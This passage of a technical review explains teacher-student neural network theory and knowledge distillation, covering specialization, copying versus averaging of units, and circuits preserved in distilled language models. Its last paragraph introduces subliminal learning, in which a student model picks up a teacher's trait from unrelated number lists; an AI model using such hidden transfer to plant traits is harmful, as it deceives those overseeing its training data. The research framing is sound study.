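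The exponential times apply to students that reuse a fixed set of about N² examples. In online learning at the same width, Zhou and colleagues found that the student learns the linear part after about N/η examples, where η is the learning rate, and any quadratic part after about N²/η. Specialization then takes about $K^{1+\ell/2}$ examples, where ℓ is the degree of the first part above the quadratic. Online training can therefore leave the universal state in polynomial time, but only with many more than N² examples.

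The power $1+\ell/2$ follows from the growth of a single overlap. Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, they no longer pull its units in any direction. An overlap ω with a particular teacher unit then grows as

$$\frac{d\omega}{dP} \propto \frac{\eta}{KN}\,\omega^{\ell-1}$$

For tanh, where ℓ = 3, halving the overlap ω makes it grow four times more slowly, so almost all the time needed to reach a large overlap passes while ω is small. This time is proportional to $KN\,\omega_0^{2-\ell}$, where $\omega_0$ is the starting overlap. Since $\omega_0$ is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ and N is proportional to K, the time grows as $K^{1+\ell/2}$. Each student unit overlaps with K teacher units, and its largest starting overlap exceeds a typical one by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log K}$, which shortens the time slightly.

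For a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, $N^2$ is a million, $K^{2.5}$ (the requirement for tanh) is about 32 million, and $K^3$ (the requirement for ReLU) is a billion. These figures omit constant factors that depend on the learning rate and the activation function, so they only roughly indicate how far apart the stages are.

The estimate also assumes that noise from single-example updates doesn't disrupt the growth. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the learning rate would eventually have to fall as networks get larger, which would raise the requirement to about $K^\ell$, apart from logarithmic factors. But their simulations followed the lower estimate at a fixed learning rate of 0.1.

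They attribute this to an effect they call quadratic shielding. When noise disturbs the student's linear or quadratic part, training soon corrects the disturbance, which removes much of the random motion that would otherwise build up in the overlaps. They calculate that this lets a ReLU student use a learning rate about 75 times higher, although the power of K stays the same. The calculation treats the correction as exact, but real training corrects the weights only on average. Measurements support the approximation, since over long periods the overlaps wandered much less than their short-term fluctuations would suggest.

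These dynamical results are also heuristic. Zhou and colleagues assume that the overlaps are jointly Gaussian before specialization, and the error curves they calculate this way closely match simulations. When units begin to specialize, some overlaps become far too large for a Gaussian distribution, and the equations no longer apply. Several student units may align with the same teacher unit before a one-to-one matching emerges.

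The requirement of $K^{2.5}$ or $K^3$ examples may be specific to online training, which uses each example only once. Zhou and colleagues point to work by Dandi, Arnaboldi and others showing that two-layer networks can learn some directions much sooner when they reuse examples. The smallest training set from which a wide student can recover its teacher in a practical time is still unknown.

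## Students smaller or larger than the teacher

Most of the results so far concern students with as many hidden units as their teachers. In practice the sizes usually differ: the student is typically smaller in distillation and larger when a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels. A student with fewer units than its teacher (K below M) can't recover them all, while a student with more (K above M) has enough to recover them all but also has surplus units whose role needs explaining.

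### Fewer units than the teacher

Saad and Solla extended their analysis to students with K below M, again with output weights of 1 and perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1. Training goes through the same stages as with equal sizes, and each student unit ends up aligned with a different teacher unit. This leaves M − K teacher units unmatched. For a small learning rate and large K, a student unit's final overlaps are approximately

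$$\text{own teacher unit: } 1 - 0.92\,\frac{M-K}{K^2} \qquad \text{other matched units: } 0.71\,\frac{M-K}{K^3} \qquad \text{unmatched units: } \frac{1}{K}$$

The last value has a simple explanation. If each of K student vectors contains 1/K of an unmatched teacher vector, together they contain all of it. With a linear activation function, this would reproduce the unmatched unit exactly. With the error function, the student misses only the nonlinear part of that unit's output. The final error is

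$$\epsilon_g = \frac{M-K}{24\pi K^2}\Big[4K^2(\pi-3) + 4K(2\sqrt{3}-3) + 1\Big]$$

which is proportional to M − K. For large K, each missing unit costs about 0.0075, whereas leaving a teacher unit out altogether would cost 0.167. The ratio is 4.5%, the share of the error function's variance that lies above the linear part.

A student with adjustable output weights can also copy some teacher units exactly and use a single unit with a large output weight to approximate the sum of the others. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, analyzed this choice for error-function units and the same kind of teacher. Units with perpendicular vectors have uncorrelated outputs in this case, so the problem splits into smaller ones, each with one student unit and its own group of teacher units. The best single unit for a group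 of m teacher units has output weight m, and its vector points in the direction of the sum of their vectors. It computes the same function as a whole student on the symmetric plateau with an m-unit teacher, so the plateau formula with m in place of K gives its error, which is 0 for one teacher unit, 0.0116 for two, 0.0203 for three and 0.0362 for five.

Merging two teacher units increases the error more than adding another unit to an existing group does, so it is best for one student unit to do all the merging. With two student units and six teacher units, for example, copying one teacher unit and averaging the other five gives an error of 0.0362, while averaging two groups of three gives 0.0406. In general, with K student units and M teacher units, the best arrangement of copies and averages has K − 1 exact copies and one unit that averages the remaining M − K + 1 teacher units. Şimşek and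 colleagues proved this, and also that the gradient is zero at every arrangement of copies and averages, so training could stop at any of them. They didn't prove that no other kind of arrangement has a lower error.

Their simulations followed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from 20 random starts for each pair of sizes. When K was below about 0.46M, every run ended with K − 1 copies and one average. Above about 0.6M, every run ended with each student unit approximately copying a different teacher unit, much as in Saad and Solla's solution. Between those thresholds, the outcome depended on the starting weights. The all-copies arrangement has the lower error only above about 0.75M. (Saad and Solla's formula, with its fixed output weights, would put this crossover at 0.77M in very large networks.) So between about 0.6M and 0.75M, every run ended in an arrangement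 with a higher error than the student could achieve. These thresholds come from students with 8, 12 or 16 hidden units and one idealized kind of teacher, so they may not hold elsewhere.

It is hard to tell from the error which arrangement a student has. For K = 10 and M = 12, Saad and Solla's formula gives an error of 0.0202, and nine copies with one average give 0.0203. A low error also doesn't mean that the student has recovered most of the teacher. With nine copies and one average, a 10-unit student can reproduce 97% of the variance of a 30-unit teacher's output, although 21 teacher units have no individual counterpart. A single averaging unit would reach 95.5%.

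ReLU students ended up in similar arrangements, but with a less clean separation between copying and averaging. In students with two units, the averaging unit had a negative overlap with the teacher unit that the other unit copied. In students with 12 units, each unit approximately copied a different teacher unit when the teacher had 16 or 24 units. When the teacher had 32, the students came close to an arrangement in which 11 units each copied one teacher unit and the twelfth averaged the rest.

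Şimşek and colleagues suggest using these results to choose a small student's starting weights in distillation. If the student is nearly as wide as the teacher, each student unit should start as a copy of a different teacher unit. If the student is much narrower, one unit should start as an average of teacher units. They leave open whether this works for teachers whose vectors aren't perpendicular or for more realistic inputs.

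### Surplus units and noisy labels

Goldt and colleagues studied students with K above M in online learning. They kept all output weights at 1 and added random noise with standard deviation σ to each label. Without noise, the error of an error-function student falls to zero. With a little noise and a small learning rate η, it levels off at

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\Big(K - M + \frac{M}{\sqrt{3}}\Big)$$

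One can derive this by considering a single student vector late in training. The noise in the labels pushes the vector around at random, and the gradient pulls it back. Both effects are proportional to $\langle g'(x)^2\rangle$, the mean squared slope of the activation function. The slope therefore cancels, and the vector's mean squared distance from its noise-free position settles at $\eta\sigma^2/2$, whether or not the unit has a teacher unit to match. This displacement changes the output in proportion to the slope, so it adds

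$$\frac{1}{2}\,\langle g'(x)^2\rangle\,\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad \langle g'(x)^2\rangle = \frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{1+2Q}}$$

to the error, where Q is the squared length of the student vector. A unit that has matched a teacher unit has Q = 1 and contributes $\sigma^2\eta/(2\pi\sqrt{3})$. A surplus unit has a vector close to zero and contributes $\sigma^2\eta/(2\pi)$, about 1.7 times as much, because its sums stay near zero, where the error function is steepest. Adding up M matched and K − M surplus units gives the formula.

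A five-unit student of a two-unit teacher thus ends with 3.6 times the error of a two-unit student. It still recovers both teacher units, but its three other units carry no information about the teacher and add noise to the output.

Goldt and colleagues tried to remove this penalty. Weight decay didn't help in any of their tests. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to 1/K only made the error level off as students grew. But when they trained on small fixed sets of examples instead, students larger than the teacher had the lowest error.

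ReLU students with fixed output weights also had a final error that grew with K − M, but all of their hidden units overlapped with teacher units, instead of splitting into M matched units and K − M empty ones. Several ReLU units can divide up a teacher unit even when their output weights are fixed. For example, two student units with vectors 0.3B and 0.7B together produce exactly the same output as one unit with vector B.

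### Several student units for one teacher unit

When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of error-function students, a larger student had a lower final error. In a student with five units and a two-unit teacher, two student units aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other. The output weights in each group added up to approximately the teacher unit's output weight. Each group therefore computes a weighted average of several noisy copies, and the noise partly cancels. For a teacher with one hidden unit and output weight v, the final error at small learning rates is

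$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2 v^2}{2\sqrt{3}\,\pi K}$$

The factor 1/K follows from the earlier calculation. Each of the K copies has an output weight of v/K, which divides its contribution to the error by K², so the K contributions add up to a factor of 1/K.

Some large students didn't get this far. They stayed on a long plateau with their units unevenly distributed among the teacher units, because correcting the distribution would have reduced the error only slightly. In ReLU students with both layers trained, the final error stayed about the same as K grew. Goldt and colleagues suggest this is because ReLU units don't specialize cleanly enough to form such groups.

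Duplicates can form even when the output weights aren't trained. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) fixed the output weights so that each student unit counts only M/K as much as a teacher unit. With K = 4 student units and M = 2 teacher units, it takes a pair of student units to replace each teacher unit, and the student's units formed two such pairs. With noisy labels, the final error again fell roughly as 1/K.

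Without noise, the student's units approach the teacher's much more slowly than its outputs do. Suppose two student vectors near the same teacher vector B are B + d and B − d. Their deviations cancel to first order in the combined output, leaving an output difference proportional to d² and a squared error proportional to d⁴. The gradient that reduces d is then almost zero. Richert and colleagues found that d shrinks as $1/\sqrt{P/N}$ and the error as $1/(P/N)^2$, so a hundred times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of 10,000 but bring each unit only ten times closer to its teacher unit. When K = M, both d and the error shrink exponentially.

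These small deviations make it harder to identify the duplicates. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, trained students with five units per teacher unit until each student unit nearly copied a teacher unit. In their ten-unit student, the component of a unit's vector at right angles to the matching teacher vector averaged only about 0.04. They then selected the student units that best preserved the information in the hidden layer's activity, without using the teacher's weights. With exact copies and a two-unit teacher, selecting two student units gave one copy of each teacher unit. In the trained student, the selection had to include four of the ten units to represent both teacher units equally. For a five-unit teacher, it had to include 15 of 25.

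Whether duplicates form can depend on details of the starting weights that don't affect the output. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's output weight by a positive factor and dividing its incoming vector by the same factor doesn't change what the unit computes. It does change how fast the unit's direction turns, because the gradient on the incoming vector is proportional to the output weight. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, started eight student units with the same direction and the same contribution to the output, and trained them on a one-unit teacher. When their weights had the same relative scale, all eight turned toward the teacher vector and each kept an eighth of the output. When one unit had a large output weight and a short incoming vector, and the others had small output weights and long incoming vectors, that unit quickly aligned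 with the teacher and removed the error before the others had turned. The other units' contributions then shrank to zero. The two students computed the same function as each other at the start of training and again at the end, although only the first ended with duplicates.

Wang proved this outcome for Gaussian inputs when the starting angle is at most 60 degrees and the difference in scale is large enough. In experiments with two teacher units and eight student units that started in different directions, changing only the scales also changed which student units matched the teacher's.

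### A small gradient on every example

The results above on oversized students mostly assume Gaussian inputs and a single hidden layer. *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2020) proves a result for ReLU networks of any depth without assuming a particular input distribution. The student has the same number of layers as the teacher and at least as many units in each. If the gradient reaching the student's first hidden layer is small enough on every training example, then each first-layer teacher unit that meets certain conditions has at least one matching student unit.

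- Enough training inputs lie close to the teacher unit's crease, and the inputs as a whole are well spread out.
- No other teacher unit has nearly the same direction and bias.
- Some student unit is active on a sizeable share of the inputs near the crease, and its effect on the output has some component in common with the teacher unit's.
- The training set also includes copies of each input, shifted slightly in both directions along every input axis.

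The proof resembles the argument about spare units at exactly zero error. It assumes one hidden layer, unlimited examples and a gradient of exactly zero. On inputs where a student unit is active, the gradient reaching it is a weighted sum of the activations of all student and teacher units. As before, the terms must cancel within each group. Here a group consists of the units with the same crease, so a teacher unit's term can cancel only if a student unit has that crease.

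Requiring a small gradient on every example is much stronger than requiring that training has stopped. Training stops when the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, which also happens at bad local minima. In a network with one hidden layer and a single output, the gradient reaching an active unit is the error on that example times the unit's output weight, so the condition amounts to a small error on nearly every example. Like the identifiability theorems, Tian's result describes students that already fit the teacher and doesn't show that training will produce them. But it allows a small remaining error and a finite training set.

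With one hidden layer, the theorem requires on the order of $(K+M)^{5/2}N^3/\varepsilon$ examples, including the shifted copies, where ε is the permitted difference between matching units, both in bias and in the sine of the angle between their vectors. The gradient must be below about $\varepsilon/\big(5(K+M)^{3/2}\sqrt{N}\big)$ times a factor that depends on how strongly the two units affect the output. For 100 inputs, a five-unit teacher, a 15-unit student and ε = 0.1, or about six degrees, this is 0.00002 times that factor. With more layers, the number of examples required can grow exponentially with depth, and the theorem still covers only the first hidden layer. Because the theorem uses the sine of the angle, it also counts exactly opposite vectors as matching when their biases are close to zero. It therefore doesn't rule out the reversed ReLU committee, whose vectors are all opposite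 to the teacher's.

The strength factor implies that student units should match teacher units with large output weights first, while the gradient is still fairly large. Tian observed this in experiments with 20 teacher units of different strengths, where the weakest remained unmatched for a very long time. In other experiments, student units that resembled no teacher unit ended up with small output weights. This agrees with a second theorem, by which such units contribute nothing under similar conditions and can be removed. In four-layer networks, student units matched teacher units in every layer, but best in the lowest. Wider students matched more teacher units, while students of the teacher's size often remained stuck even after long training.

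### Teachers that are hard to recover

Students the same size as their teacher get stuck more often with some teachers than with others. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of teacher, each with one hidden layer.

- **Maximally dissimilar** teachers have incoming vectors that point in directions as different as possible, without being exactly opposite. Half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1.
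- **Standard** teachers have random Gaussian incoming vectors and no biases, as in much of the theoretical literature.
- **Minimally dissimilar** teachers have incoming vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, output weights of +1 and evenly spaced biases.

The students were trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs, first by gradient flow and then with a more precise optimizer. A run counted as successful if its final error was below $10^{-18}$. There was a wide gap between the errors of successful and unsuccessful runs. The table gives the share of completed runs that succeeded for ReLU students with K = M.

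| Teacher | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden units, 2 inputs | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 hidden units, 2 inputs | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 hidden units, 2 inputs | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 hidden units, 4 inputs | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 hidden units, 8 inputs | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 hidden units, 16 inputs | 73% | 63% | 48% |

Recovery was harder with more hidden units and easier with more inputs, up to eight. With 16 hidden units and two inputs, about a fifth of the runs finished in the time allowed, and at most 10% of those succeeded. The activation function also matters. For tanh students with four hidden units and eight inputs, the success rate was at least 94% for all three kinds of teacher, but with two inputs it ranged from 82% for maximally dissimilar teachers to 38% for minimally dissimilar ones. Most of the physics calculations use perpendicular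 teacher vectors, which are far from the hardest case, so those calculations may make recovery look easier than it is for teachers with similar units.

The unsuccessful runs ended in two kinds of local minimum. In an out-of-bounds minimum, at least one student unit's crease has moved beyond all the training inputs. The unit is then either inactive on every example and receives no gradient, or active on every example and behaves like a linear unit. In an interior minimum, every crease lies among the inputs, but the units are arranged wrongly. For instance, two student units may align with the same teacher unit and leave another teacher unit unmatched.

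Students of minimally dissimilar teachers more often had units out of bounds, while students of maximally dissimilar teachers more often failed in interior minima. To test whether the units' directions or the signs of their output weights were responsible, Sandbrink and colleagues gave the dissimilar teachers output weights of the same sign and gave the similar teachers mixed signs. Both kinds were almost as hard to recover as the minimally dissimilar teachers, so a teacher is easy to recover only if its units differ in both direction and output-weight sign. The same-sign teachers mainly caused out-of-bounds failures, and the mixed-sign teachers mainly caused interior ones.

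A student unit's crease is especially likely to leave the data if the unit's output weight starts with the wrong sign. In tests with one unit in each network, no student that started with the wrong sign succeeded. Training the output weights faster and the biases more slowly gives the sign time to change before the crease leaves the data. This raised the success rate for all three kinds of teacher, but switching to the Adam optimizer did not.

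Surplus student units can help too, since a spare unit may match a teacher unit that the others have missed. Şimşek and others (2021), cited by Sandbrink and colleagues, counted the sets of zero-error solutions and the sets of points where training can stall because of the network's symmetries. The zero-error sets outnumber the others once the student has about 1.5 times as many hidden units as the teacher, whatever the teacher's weights. This doesn't guarantee that a student will match a particular teacher, and in *Expand-and-Cluster*, students twice as wide as the hardest teachers rarely matched them.

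## What distillation preserves inside trained networks

Engineers distil networks with dozens of layers that learned their hidden units from photographs or text. How far the analytic results apply to such networks depends on exactly what the student trains on and which of the theory's assumptions hold.

### From output probabilities to a loss

A network that sorts inputs into classes computes one number per class, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the only classes are the digits 2, 3 and 7, and an image of a 2 gets the logits 10, 5 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. This 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but that appears only in the ratio of the last two probabilities, which are so small that they have little influence on training.

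Rich Caruana and others avoided the problem by training small networks on the logits themselves. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced a more general method, which they called distillation. They divide the logits $z_i$ by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This temperature is unrelated to the training noise that physicists also call temperature. At T = 5, the three probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student trains at the same temperature to minimize the cross-entropy $C = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where p is the teacher's softened probabilities and q is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two match. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

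The gradient of this loss with respect to a student logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. At high temperature, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$. If each network's logits average zero and there are c classes, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{cT^2}\,(z_i - z_i^*)$$

where $z_i^*$ is the teacher's logit. Up to a constant, this is the gradient of the squared difference between the logits. Distillation at high temperature is therefore the squared-error training that physicists analyze, with one output per class. At lower temperatures, the student pays little attention to the teacher's very negative logits. Hinton and his co-authors usually added a second, smaller loss on the correct labels. They multiplied the first loss by $T^2$ to keep the balance between the two when the temperature changed.

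"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports a test on handwritten digits in which a teacher with two layers of 1,200 ReLU units made 67 errors. A network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are all the words and word fragments that could come next in a text. A student can train on the teacher's full probabilities at every position, or only on text that the teacher has written. Training on text gives the student one word per position, and the student maximizes the probability q it assigns to that word. If the teacher draws words according to its probabilities p, the average of $-\log q$ over many draws is $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, the same loss as before. With unlimited text, both methods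 therefore have the same target. But a continuation with a probability of 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand draws from the same context, and most contexts occur only once. This makes sampled text a much noisier source of information about the teacher, though it has the practical advantage of not requiring access to the teacher's probabilities.

### The theory's assumptions in practice

The identifiability theorems compare two networks of the same type, such as tanh or ReLU networks. In transformers, the query and key components could still differ even if student and teacher computed the same function. Students also often have fewer layers than their teachers, so it isn't obvious which layers to compare. DistilGPT-2 has six layers, while its teacher, GPT-2, has twelve. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared the two models' hidden activations using CKA,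 a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one layer match those in another. The student's last layer scored 0.31 against the teacher layer with the same number, but late layers at the same relative depth scored 0.79.

The second assumption, that the student can represent the teacher's function, fails whenever distillation is used for compression. A student that is too small can't recover all of the teacher's units, and in two-layer networks we can tell little from its error about which units it copied and which it averaged. The assumption is sure to hold only in self-distillation, where the student and teacher have the same architecture.

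Gaussian inputs cover the whole input space, while photographs and sentences occupy a small part of it. Such data don't determine a ReLU unit that never switches on or off within that part, or the student's behavior outside it. This sometimes does little harm. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a student's training images. The student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they raised the constant that the network adds to its logit for 3. The teacher's probabilities on images of other digits had taught the student most of what it needed to recognize threes. Artificially broadening the inputs is not a simple fix, however. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that adding noise images or unrelated photographs made students both less accurate and less like their teachers.

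In theoretical work, the student usually starts from random weights, so any resemblance to the teacher must come from the teacher's outputs. In practice, engineers often copy some of the teacher's weights into the student. Hugging Face (2019) published code for distilling the language model BERT that copies six of the teacher's 12 layers into the student before training. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues found in *How to Distill your BERT* that the choice of layers significantly affected performance when they distilled BERT for specific tasks. Copying weights makes an internal match more likely, but the match is then no evidence that outputs convey internal structure.

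The assumption of near-zero error is the most important, because the theorems do not apply to two networks that compute different functions. How close distilled students come to zero error is an empirical question.

### How often students agree with their teachers

Fidelity is the agreement between a student's predictions and its teacher's. High fidelity doesn't prove imitation, since two networks that are right on 75% and 95% of inputs must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with a second one, distilled in the same way from a different teacher.

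In the first experiment, an easy case, the teacher was a small image classifier trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and the student had the same architecture. After training on the teacher's outputs for enough further images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

The result was different for ResNet-56, a much deeper network, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the teacher's architecture but agreed with the teacher on less than 80% of the test images, even with 50,000 artificial images added to its training set. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it could not have been a perfect copy. When the teacher combined five networks, the best of many ways of distorting the training images raised agreement to 86%. Students of a different teacher often agreed with this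 one nearly as well, so much of the agreement came from student and teacher both classifying images correctly.

A student might disagree with its teacher because the examples didn't determine the teacher's function, or because training failed to reproduce the teacher even on those examples. To test this, the researchers distilled a ResNet-20 into a network with the same architecture and measured agreement on the training images. Agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training ended in a poor solution when the student started a quarter of the way to the teacher or less, but reached nearly 100% agreement when it started three eighths of the way.

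A perfect solution therefore existed, but training from random weights didn't find it. This resembles how local minima and metastable states trap students in two-layer networks, although Stanton and his co-authors compared hidden activity, not individual units. Students that started from random weights had CKA scores of 0.89 to 0.94 with their teacher at three depths, yet disagreed with it on 23% of test images. Two networks can thus have a high CKA score and still differ substantially in function.

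In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and LLaMA language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from teachers with up to 14 billion. They trained the students on both teacher-written text and the teachers' full output probabilities. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen model's average score on mathematical problems by about 10%. On two of six mathematical tests, students with higher scores gave the same final answer as their teacher significantly less often, while the other four tests showed no significant relation. Size may partly explain the lower agreement, because larger students scored higher and also agreed less with their teachers.

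The researchers also measured how much the wording of the students' written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. The overlap had no significant relation to scores on any of the six tests. Written reasoning is a form of output, so this measures fidelity, not internal computation. The students did depend on the teacher's signal. When the researchers added strong random noise to the teacher's logits, one student's score fell from 56% to 6%.

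### Components kept, merged and lost

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word's representation separately. GPT-2 has 12 layers and DistilGPT-2 has six, with 12 heads per layer in both. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the circuits the two models use to continue a number sequence scattered through a text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2".

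To find the circuits, they replaced each component's activity with its average on scrambled prompts and measured how much the logit difference fell. The logit difference is the logit of the correct next number minus that of the last number given. They counted a component as part of the circuit if replacing its activity reduced this difference by at least 20%. They worked out each head's role from its attention pattern and checked the roles with further interventions. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

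| Role of the head | Teacher | Student | Drop in teacher | Drop in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | layer 1, head 5 | none found | 28% | – |
| Detects numerals | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves numerals to the last word | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the next number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

Three of the four teacher heads have a counterpart in the student, which depends on each much more heavily than the teacher does. Haskins and Adams also compared the two models' MLPs by the main directions of their activity. The student's layer 4 MLP resembles the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, so they conclude that it merges the two. The teacher's layer 8 MLP, which pushes the model to repeat the last number, has no close counterpart in the student.

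Disabling a single component lowered the student's performance by 12.2% on average and GPT-2's by 3.1%. The student also depended more on single components in two other pairs. The drops were 16.9% for DistilBERT and 6.3% for BERT, and 2.2% and 0.8% for Llama models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. A small model may depend more on each component because it has fewer of them. Attributing the difference to distillation would require comparing the student with an equally small model trained without a teacher.

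Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score, from 0 to 1, that combines the similarity of matched components with their importance for the task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.95 on number sequences. But GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which were never teacher and student, score 0.77, so the 0.95 is weaker evidence of preserved structure than it would be if such pairs scored near 0.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied two other circuits in the same GPT-2 pair. One completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 favored the right name in 94.8% of prompts and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. In GPT-2, name-mover heads in the late layers attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Some student heads' attention patterns correlated with a name mover's, by up to 0.78, but none favored the right name.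 Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the student may favor names it has seen more often, but they didn't test this.

The other circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The student did this correctly 87.3% of the time, and the teacher 94.0%. In GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 compares the years, and its attention pattern had a correlation of 0.945 with that of head 1 in the student's layer 4. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation preserved this circuit by moving it to an earlier layer, while the name circuit collapsed because it didn't fit into six layers. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the whole year circuit in the student.

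### Circuits that may have been copied beforehand

Another explanation, suggested by the positions of the matching heads, is that the student started with copies of the teacher's heads. Hugging Face's code for BERT copies teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 into student layers 0 to 5. If DistilGPT-2 started in the same way, head 4 of teacher layer 4 was copied to head 4 of student layer 2, head 11 of layer 7 to head 11 of layer 3, and head 1 of layer 9 to head 1 of layer 4. These are the three pairs in the table, and the last is also the pair that compares years. The weaker matches in the name circuit also fit this explanation. The student head that Haskins and Adams matched to a name mover in layer 9 is in the position where the code would have copied a different name mover, from layer 11.

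The missing components also fit this explanation, since the code skips layers 1 and 8 when copying, and those layers contain the head and the MLP that the student lacks. Distillation may therefore have kept what had already been copied, with little or no transfer through the outputs. Copying would not guarantee that a component's function survives, since the student would have started with copies of three of the teacher's five name movers, and they no longer work as name movers.

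Some evidence suggests that copying doesn't explain every match. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that head 5 of layer 1 helps encode the starting year in both DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, although the code would have copied the student's layer 1 from the teacher's layer 2. In the BERT pair, the heads that Haskins and Adams matched on number sequences aren't in the positions that copying predicts. Training may have re-created these functions, or the matches may be loose, since both BERT models did poorly on this task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say only that DistilGPT-2 started from every other teacher layer, so the exact six layers are inferred from the head positions. Neither study compared the student with one that had started from random weights.

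### Training on internal activity as well

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, added a term to the loss that rewards the student for resembling the teacher inside:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \text{CKA})$$

The sum runs over pairs of student and teacher heads, and λ sets its weight. To compute CKA for a pair, one tabulates how similar each head's activity is for every two inputs, centers both tables and correlates their entries:

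$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} S_{ab}\,S'_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} S_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} S'^{\,2}_{ab}}}$$

Rotating a head's activity leaves its table unchanged. A score of 1 therefore amounts to a linear match, not to unit recovery.

The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 and 3 billion. The tasks were to remember which object is in which box and to infer what a character in a story believes. Researchers had already identified the teacher's circuits for both. Wadhwa and his co-authors paired teacher and student heads whose removal had similar effects on performance, and trained only the heads in the student's circuit, 11% to 15% of the total.

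On the box task, the larger student's accuracy was 0.72 before training, 0.78 after ordinary distillation and 0.82 with the internal term, compared with 0.85 for the teacher. On the belief task, it was 0.58, 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.76 for the teacher. Pairing heads at random reduced accuracy below its starting level. Matching whole layers instead of heads gave 0.79 on the box task and 0.63 on the belief task, so the choice of heads contributed to the gain.

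Measurements inside the smaller student show more directly that training on outputs alone only slightly increased its internal match with the teacher. On the box task, the average CKA between paired heads was 0.37 before training. Training the circuit heads on outputs alone raised it to 0.41, and adding the internal term raised it to 0.71. The rank correlation between paired heads' causal effects on the answer rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with outputs alone and to 0.55 with the internal term.

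In the second case, CKA was expected to rise because it was part of the loss, but the causal effects were not expected. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the method has narrow requirements: access to the teacher's activity, a known circuit, and a student that already has a weak version of the ability. The pairing of heads is also heuristic, since two heads can be equally important but do different jobs.

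### Whether the students were simply too small

DistilGPT-2 has 72 attention heads and GPT-2 has 144, so the student could never have matched its teacher head for head. The missing heads are therefore not evidence that a teacher's outputs would fail to convey a circuit to a larger student. Comparisons of these two models can only show which computations survive when the student doesn't have room for all of them.

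Limited capacity doesn't fully explain the failures, however. The name circuit needs only a few successive steps, which could in principle fit in six layers. DistilBERT, which also has six layers, does well on the same kind of sentence. Haskins and Adams measured a logit difference of 3.7 in favor of the right name, compared with 5.3 for BERT. (The task may be easier for these models, which read text in both directions.) In the circuit distillation experiments, the same small student matched its teacher's internals much more closely once the loss penalized internal differences.

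The objection doesn't apply to the ResNet experiments, because the student had the same architecture as the teacher and would have had zero error with the teacher's weights. Yet when trained from a random initialization, it failed to match even the teacher's outputs. An equally direct test for circuits would be to distil a language model into a randomly initialized model with the same architecture and compare their attention heads one by one, but none of these circuit studies does this.

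## Transfer between networks that start from the same weights

Sharing starting weights with its teacher also changes what a student can learn from the teacher's outputs. In 2025, researchers found that such a student can acquire a trait from outputs that have no apparent connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

### Lists of numbers from a teacher that loves owls

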